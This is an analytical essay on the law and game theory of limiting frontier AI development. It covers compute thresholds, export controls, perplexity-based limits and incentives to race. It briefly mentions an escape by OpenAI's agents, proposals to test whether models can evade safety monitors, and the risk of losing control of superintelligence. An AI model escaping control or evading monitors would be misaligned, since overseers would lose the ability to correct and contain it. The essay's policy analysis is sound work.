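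Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works. Audits should make violations easier to detect, but the auditor checks the company against the framework the company wrote, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. Employees may be the better source of information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal reporting channel through which the company must give an employee who raises a concern monthly updates on its response.

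The laws also leave a gap for companies with little revenue. A developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold has only lighter duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model. The main penalty sections in the California and New York laws cover only large developers. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale could therefore train a frontier model without risking a fine under either section.

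### China's rules for public services

China imposed binding rules on developers of generative AI before the West did. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, make a company responsible for the legality of its training data and for what its system produces. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

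This comes closer to licensing than anything in the Western laws, because officials can keep a chatbot off the market. But they mainly look for political and other unlawful content, and a model that answers politically sensitive questions correctly may still be good at hacking. The Measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so, like the EU's Act, they mostly don't regulate work inside the laboratory.

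### Washington against the states, and its own exception

The US federal government has no general statute on frontier AI development and has tried to limit state laws on the subject. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, specifically including those on AI development, by passing a federal law that overrides them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

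States have continued to regulate, and Illinois passed its law after both documents appeared. All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules, if any exist, but Illinois allows this only if the federal rules include independent audits.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, which disclaims mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not tell foreigners from Americans at short notice.

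The department did this under export law by sending an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never on this scale. The department may have exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued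 to have the directive struck down.

*US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (The News International, 2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the letter. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (LBC, 2026). The government also asked, rather than ordered, one rival, OpenAI, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

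A government that had just said it would not license models was able to take a leading one off the market within a day. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that American law cannot stop a release. But the power is poorly suited to restraining dangerous development, because it concerns foreigners' access and did not prevent Anthropic from training a more dangerous successor with American staff. The letter was also secret, and a court could still decide that the statute did not authorise it.

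Congress could provide a proper basis, for instance through the Senate bill that Stan described. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have worked on their own draft. Neither had become law by early December 2026. A federal statute that included a power to block releases would be stronger than any state law, but one that preempted the state laws and replaced them with only voluntary testing would leave the United States with less binding law on development than it has now.

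### Chip export controls

The best evidence that law can slow AI development comes from rules on hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and loosened the limits several times. These rules avoid many of the difficulties of the safety laws. Chips are physical goods from a handful of companies, a seller who needs a licence must get it before shipping them, and officials do not have to judge whether a model is dangerous.

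Chinese developers found a legal way round the export rules by renting computing power. A data centre in a third country could buy Nvidia chips and sell computing time to a Chinese company, which then trained its models without importing the chips. This remained possible partly because, as Mayer Brown describes the law, remote access does not count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over such access, but the bill was still pending in June.

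The department has since regulated the chips themselves. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The requirement applies to a kind of transaction that American officials already know how to license.

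*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips.

Suppose a Chinese company's new model is three months behind the best American one at release, and American models improve steadily. Just before its next release, the company would be nine months behind if it releases a model every six months, or fifteen if it releases one every twelve. The gap at release might also widen, since the company would have less computing power for each model.

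The forecast of a complete loss of access comes from anonymous sources, and the rule had been in force for less than three weeks by early December. Data centres may get licences, or conceal who their customers are. Smugglers have also taken restricted chips into China despite the earlier rules. A company short of chips can save computing power through distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

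Four years of controls have clearly not stopped Chinese developers. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The controls may still have slowed them. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller or have closed, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

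The difference in hardware is much larger. Epoch AI found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

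Critics of the controls reply that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which American law could not control. There is some evidence for this. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. This shows substitution only in answering users' questions, which is easier to move to domestic chips than training a frontier model. If Huawei also catches up in training, the controls will have caused a delay of some years. The value of that delay depends on what happened in the meantime, and the controls do not require anyone to do safety work.

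American export controls on chips also restrain a rival country's developers. American developers may buy as many chips as they can afford, while the controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips without requiring them to be more careful. This probably explains much of the controls' political success, since most of the burden falls on foreigners, apart from Nvidia's lost sales. As of 3 December, Congress was considering still stricter controls in its annual defence bill. Belfield's proposal to make access to large amounts of compute conditional on following safety rules would extend such restrictions to the government's own national champions.

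## How a law can define dangerous development

A law against dangerous AI development has to specify which projects count as dangerous, usually before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Legislators therefore pick something they can measure, such as the amount of compute used in training, and hope that it corresponds to the danger. A limit on training compute would be over-inclusive, meaning that it covers harmless conduct, if it stopped a weather service from training a very large forecasting model. It would also be under-inclusive, meaning that it misses conduct it was meant to prevent, if it allowed someone to train a small model that was good at designing viruses.

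If a law defines dangerous development too narrowly, better enforcement cannot fix the problem, because a company outside the definition has broken no rule. In California, for example, the escape of OpenAI's agents did not count as a critical safety incident. A definition that is too broad wastes inspectors' time and turns harmless companies into opponents of the law.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine as early as possible whether the law covers them. These aims conflict with accuracy, because a developer knows before training what it will put into a model, but the danger depends on the model that training produces.

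### Training compute

Compute is popular with legislators because a developer can calculate it in advance. For language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵, and far below California's 10²⁶. Large runs are also conspicuous, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, defends compute as a measure for the near term because a run can produce evidence before the model is finished.

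A fixed compute threshold weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Suppose developers need only a third as much each year as the year before. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the law passed would then take 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, after two years, and 10²⁵ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²³, after four. The later model would be just as dangerous, but it would use about 1 per cent of the compute that triggers the law.

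A third is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Over four years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 780 at the fast end of that range and about 11 at the slow end.

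| Years after the law passes | Compute need halves every 14 months | Falls to a third each year | Halves every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

Newer evidence suggests that outsiders have, if anything, underestimated the progress. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California requires a report on a new model only above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the law may not have required one for most of the year's Claude models. A commenter on the post points out that the strongest models, Mythos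 and Fable, could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, so the law can apply to the company even if many of its models fall below the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many companies. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, including some far behind the leaders. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A threshold meant to pick out the few leading developers therefore has to rise with the size of the largest runs, while one meant to catch every model that could help make a biological weapon has to fall as algorithms improve. California mainly wanted to cover the leaders. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes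 the target as developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

Training compute also leaves out the computing power used to run a model. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better with more time. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. If long reasoning improved a model as much as ten times more training would, the four-year figure would fall from 1.2 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, about one eight-hundredth of the original threshold. But the model must repeat this reasoning for every question, so someone with few chips could ask only a few hard ones. A law could also count the compute available for running models, though it would then cover much of the ordinary business of data centres.

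### Revenue and spending

Revenue measures the company and gives an official no information about the model. But accountants already check it, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts a new training run. Legislators mostly use it to spare small firms. An amendment to SB 53 set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million a year to avoid over-burdening start-ups, according to the California State Assembly. In a later analysis, the California Assembly (2025) reported that legislators had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The change exempted a company with $300 million in revenue from the heavier duties, although its models were no safer than before. A start-up that relies on investors' money instead of revenue is also exempt.

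A threshold based on spending would cover that start-up. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. But spending thresholds also become outdated, as compute thresholds do. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a $100 million training run would cost about $11 million after two years, even if chips get no cheaper. Companies would also dispute which costs count, such as those of failed experiments.

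### Tested capabilities

A law could define danger by what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. This definition comes closest to the harm, and better algorithms do not make it obsolete. Legislators considered a weak version for SB 53. It would have required developers to choose and state their own capability thresholds and to disclose when a model exceeded them.

The main drawback is that nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then a thief can copy it. Developers can test at intervals during training, which shortens the delay, but some abilities appear only after post-training or when someone connects the model to the right tools. A failed attempt to get dangerous help from a model is also weak evidence that the model can't provide it, since a user may find a better method months later.

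Legislators can choose which error to risk by deciding who bears the burden of proof. Requiring a regulator to prove that a model is dangerous will let some dangerous models through, while requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe will hold back some harmless ones. If the harm would be irreversible, holding back a harmless model seems much less serious than letting a dangerous one through, at least while few companies are near the threshold.

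### Categories of research

Legislators could also restrict work that makes AI more capable, regardless of a project's size or result. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, would restrict some research as well as training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a milder approach, in which each company would log its computing time by purpose and reduce the share used for capabilities research. In the paper's illustration, that share is 20 per cent with the policy, compared with 66 per cent without it.

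Such a rule would address the cause of the ageing problem. A company that faces only a limit on its models can keep discovering better algorithms, then use them all at once when the limit ends. Zach Stein-Perlman raises this objection in a comment on another LessWrong post, Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A research rule can also apply before anyone plans a large training run.

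But someone has to decide which research increases capabilities. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. A ban on reinforcement learning would therefore stop much safety training, while an exemption for safety would encourage companies to relabel their other work as safety. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to drawing this line. Research rules also restrict what scientists may study and publish more than other rules do, and a useful idea may need only a few small experiments.

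### Perplexity and the proposal for evolving limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

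loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better.

Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Such a milestone is a relaxation condition, meaning a condition in an agreement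 that loosens its limits once met.

Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks) may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Developers would all use perplexity as the measure.

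In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal is so far an outline of a voluntary commitment, although a legislature could write the same kind of limit into a statute.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it measures the result of pre-training, so a company with better algorithms reaches the limit sooner instead of staying under it. A staff member at the evaluation group METR made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

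But he argued on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used. They combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from many benchmarks. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical limit at a loss of 0.89.

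| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The limit blocks GPT-4.5 but allows two more capable models, so it is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Other models show the same problem. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pre-training has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so perplexity is more informative about 2026 than about earlier years.

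Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Stein-Perlman worries that a company could game the measure by making its model worse at predicting the test text while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy on a known set of texts, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game. A regulator could keep the test texts secret, but it would then need access to the unreleased model.

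Even honest companies get different losses per token for equally good models. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion. Differences in the test data would remain, since each company currently chooses its own.

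Kaplan would still have companies share their losses, but he wants to base limits on three other things: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the numbers. This fills the gap shown in the table, but the most important facts would emerge only after the model exists.

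A law could use both the crude measures available early and the more accurate ones that come later. A fairly low compute threshold might only require a company to register a training run and give testers access, which is a small burden for a harmless project. The test results would then determine whether the company could continue training or use the model. An outright ban based on compute alone would require much more confidence in the threshold.

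### Fixed numbers and powers to change them

All of these thresholds will need revision. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that legislators may entrench ineffective policies if they act early and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. A number in a statute is clear and hard for officials to manipulate, but only the legislature can change it. The alternative is for the legislature to delegate updates to an agency.

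California has considered both. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed, would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final law only asks the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

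If legislators act on that report during 2027 and the new definition takes effect in January 2028, the old threshold will have stood for 27 months since Newsom signed the law. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the signing will take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. This timeline assumes that nothing goes wrong, and companies that benefit from an outdated threshold have good reason to lobby for further delay.

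The case against delegating the definition to an agency is that it is the most political part of the law. An agency that could lower a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP could impose duties, perhaps with criminal penalties, on companies that no elected body had voted to regulate. It could also raise the threshold until the law covered nobody, and few voters would notice. People who want the definition updated disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall, so an agency that chose between them would be deciding the purpose of the law. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that "frontier" should keep pace with the growing capabilities of companies entering the market, which would probably mean a higher threshold, while anyone worried about what small models can do would want a lower one.

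Legislatures do delegate decisions this serious. The US Congress lets the attorney general add drugs to the list of controlled substances, which can make selling them a crime, and in 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the power to add them temporarily. But Congress had set the criteria, and courts could review the result. An AI law would need to give at least as much guidance, starting with whether the threshold should move with the leading companies or stay at a fixed level of danger.

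A legislature could avoid delegation by writing a formula into the statute, such as one that cuts the threshold to a third each year. But given the range in Epoch AI's estimate, that formula could leave the threshold almost eight times too low or ten times too high after four years, and a sudden discovery could make the error worse.

The EU's compromise seems better than either extreme. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within three months. A legislature could also set upper and lower bounds on the threshold. The agency could then respond to a new algorithm within weeks, but would need the legislature's approval to extend a rule from a handful of companies to hundreds.

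## Why states and companies might defect from limits

Even a well-defined limit will fail if the parties do better by breaking it. A party defects when it breaks or leaves an agreement for its own advantage while others keep to it. Sceptics and advocates of limits on AI both use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a party gains by defecting. They disagree mostly about which of two games the AI race resembles.

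In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Promises therefore mean little unless someone punishes the side that breaks them. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, but goes after a rabbit if he expects no help. An agreement can then hold without punishment if each side is confident that the other will keep it. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt, partly because both would gain from preventing mistakes such as overestimating the threat the other poses.

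### A worked example

Suppose two equally advanced states agree not to build superintelligence. The payoffs here are invented, and they serve only to show how the reasoning works. If both states restrain themselves, each gets 10. A state that races alone gains 30 if it succeeds and loses 100 if its project ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability q. On average it gets

30 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 30 − 130q

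The lone racer's expected payoff is more than 10 if q is below about 15 per cent. At q = 5 per cent it is 23.5, so a selfish state would cheat. But if inspectors detect a forbidden training run with probability d, and being stopped gives the racer a payoff of −10, its expected payoff becomes 23.5 × (1 − d) − 10d. That falls to 10 when d reaches about 40 per cent, so inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating.

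When q, the risk of catastrophe if one state races, is 20 per cent, the lone racer expects only 4, and a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. But it may not trust its rival. Suppose falling behind has a payoff of −20. A state that holds back while the other races then expects 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−100) = −36. Suppose also that if both race, the risk of catastrophe rises to 30 per cent and each has an even chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) − 0.3 × 100 = −26.5. Both results are terrible, but a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

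The table assumes that a second racer always raises the risk by half, as it does here.

| Risk if one state races | Race alone | Restrain while the rival races | Both race | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5 | −24 | −2.9 | Race | Race |
| 20% | 4 | −36 | −26.5 | Restrain | Race |
| 35% | −15.5 | −48 | −50.1 | Restrain | Restrain |

At 5 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if both held back. At 20 per cent, it is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, and to race otherwise. At 35 per cent, racing is a mistake whatever the rival does.

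In the stag hunt, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 61 per cent likely to do the same. If the loss from falling behind were 60 instead of 20, it would need to be 82 per cent sure. Greater fear of losing therefore doesn't change the 15 per cent threshold, but it raises the trust a state needs before it restrains itself. Inspection can provide some of that trust, and perhaps so can talks like those Washington and Beijing have begun.

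Nobody knows the true risk, q, so governments will act on their own estimates. A single government that puts the risk at 5 per cent is enough to start a race, because a rival that expects it to race will do the same, even if that rival puts the risk at 20 per cent.

### What the published models add

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives a general formula for the threshold. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. If winning safely is worth W and a catastrophe costs D, racing alone stops paying once the probability of catastrophe exceeds

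W ÷ (W + D)

The threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. One commenter replied that a leader may have a more personal motive, because superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. A leader who thinks this way has a very large W and would accept much more risk.

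In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before states prefer to pause. In their model, two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, the result depends on trust. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less attractive if it may not produce superintelligence. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it.

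The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and no experiment could check it. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing evidence such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

Two models from the research organisation RAND also make cooperation depend on perceived danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived dangers outweigh the advantage of being first, though both countries may still race. One country always builds the technology in this model, so the model applies better to a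 slowdown than to a ban. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game and allowing pre-emptive strikes worsen the outcome. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees about races that have already begun. A catastrophe would hit the loser as hard as the winner, so a state whose rival is racing anyway cannot protect itself by holding back. Because the risk is the same whether or not the state races, it does not affect the decision. The worked example gives the same result if the risk is 20 per cent whether one state races or both do. Against a racing rival, restraint then yields −36 and racing yields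 −16. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the figures would be −216 and −196, and racing would still be better by 20.

The result assumes that the second racer adds no danger. In the original example it adds ten percentage points of risk, and a state would hold back even against a racing rival if a catastrophe meant a loss of more than 195. A second project probably does add danger, because it is another system that could escape and it gives the first project a reason to skip tests. Tan is right, though, that making a catastrophe sound worse will not stop a government that thinks the catastrophe will happen anyway.

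### Would self-interest break any agreement?

Koonin opposes broad international limits on AI because, he argues, states keep agreements that demand little of them and abandon those that demand a lot. He cites the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements as evidence. Restraint on AI would demand a lot, in his view, because AI improves intelligence work, cyber operations and weapons, and the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war. Outsiders could see whether an open society was complying, but an authoritarian state could treat compliance as optional, so an agreement would mainly restrain the countries that worry him least.

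The history is broadly right, but climate change is a poor comparison. A country that cuts its emissions bears the full burden and shares the benefit with everyone, including countries that did nothing, whereas a state that gives up a dangerous AI project removes a threat to itself. Koonin counts the power a state would forgo through restraint but not the chance that its own project would destroy it. If governments put that chance above the threshold, they lose less by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, and his own rule implies that they will keep it.

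Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against the view that the United States should race to build superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat any army would probably be hard for its makers to contain, and very dangerous if they lost control of it. A rival might also go to war to stop it.

Koonin's claim about unequal compliance is stronger, but it weakens if outsiders can reliably detect cheating. China can at least control its own companies, and its compulsory registration and testing of models have not dramatically slowed innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Its regulators therefore have the means to enforce limits, but the government may still exempt its army.

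Other sceptics think a small lead could be decisive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AI because a country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them and can fire back if attacked. On the view Ash is criticising, building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with.

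Ash identifies a real reason for distrust, which corresponds to the harm of falling behind in the worked example. But he goes too far when he says that deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. By the post's formula, that holds only if the harm of catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of victory.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how long a lead lasts. If a rival soon caught up and the lone racer's prize fell from 30 to 15, racing would be worthwhile only at risks below about 4 per cent. If the lead were permanent and the prize rose to 60, racing would be worthwhile at any risk up to 31 per cent. Current evidence suggests that leads are short, since the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. The Carnegie Endowment adds that America's lead in safety testing is far from guaranteed. But Aschenbrenner expects AI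 to speed up its own development, in which case today's gaps would be a poor guide to future ones.

*America First*, a 2026 blog post, takes the opposite view of the gap and asks whether the United States could slow down on its own. It argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, so there may be no rival close enough to overtake it. This seems too confident about a three-month gap, but it exposes a tension in the case for racing, since a larger American lead gives the United States more time to spend on safety. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish racer.

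### Have great powers ever given up a useful weapon?

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) review arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. If advanced AI is such a technology, a treaty among major powers to limit its development would have no clear precedent.

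Three arms control treaties may be weaker evidence that states will accept limits than they appear. Major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had nuclear weapons, which British analysts considered a far better deterrent. The convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit when few people thought that would be useful, and it restricted deployment instead of development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look viable.

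This warning is serious but weaker than it first appears, because there are few comparable technologies and few of them threatened their own makers as an uncontrollable AI would. Biological weapons are the closest case, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves note that the danger to one's own side limited their military value. Advocates of restraint on AI cite the same kind of danger. It helped make the Biological Weapons Convention acceptable but did not stop the Soviet programme.

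Later nuclear agreements suggest that limits are also easier to keep when exceeding them brings little advantage. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, extra warheads added little, and both accepted limits on how many they deployed. Limits on AI would be easier to keep if there were a level beyond which extra capability added little, but nobody has found one.

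### The benefits a limit would forgo

Koonin's second argument would apply even if states trusted each other. Few people miss nuclear weapons if their country never built them, but AI already helps with drug discovery, diagnosis, weather forecasting and farming. Doctors, farmers, teachers and eventually patients would therefore oppose a limit, as would AI companies. He thinks public anger about AI is directed at how people use it and at its energy needs, and hardly at all at frontier development. He concludes that no government could sustain a limit for long, whatever treaty it had signed.

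A limit on training new frontier models would leave existing ones in use. A hospital would keep its diagnostic system but lose any improvement the next models might have brought. Opinion polls also cast doubt on Koonin's reading of the public. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey of February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Roussel and colleagues cite another poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable.

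People give up nothing by answering this way, and their support might fall if a limit delayed a cancer treatment. The loss also grows the longer a limit lasts. A one-year pause might delay a few discoveries, but after ten years voters could point to many people whom better AI might have saved. This argument is therefore strongest against permanent bans, and weaker against a limit that would be relaxed once a condition is met, as long as the parties believe that someone will eventually meet it.

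Koonin does support agreements on a few narrow uses, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons and attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His reasons fit the game-theoretic models, because breaking such an agreement brings little benefit and could do enormous harm. But a general-purpose model may be capable of these uses as well as beneficial ones, in which case a narrow agreement has to limit the model itself or rely on its safeguards.

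### Punishments larger than the gain

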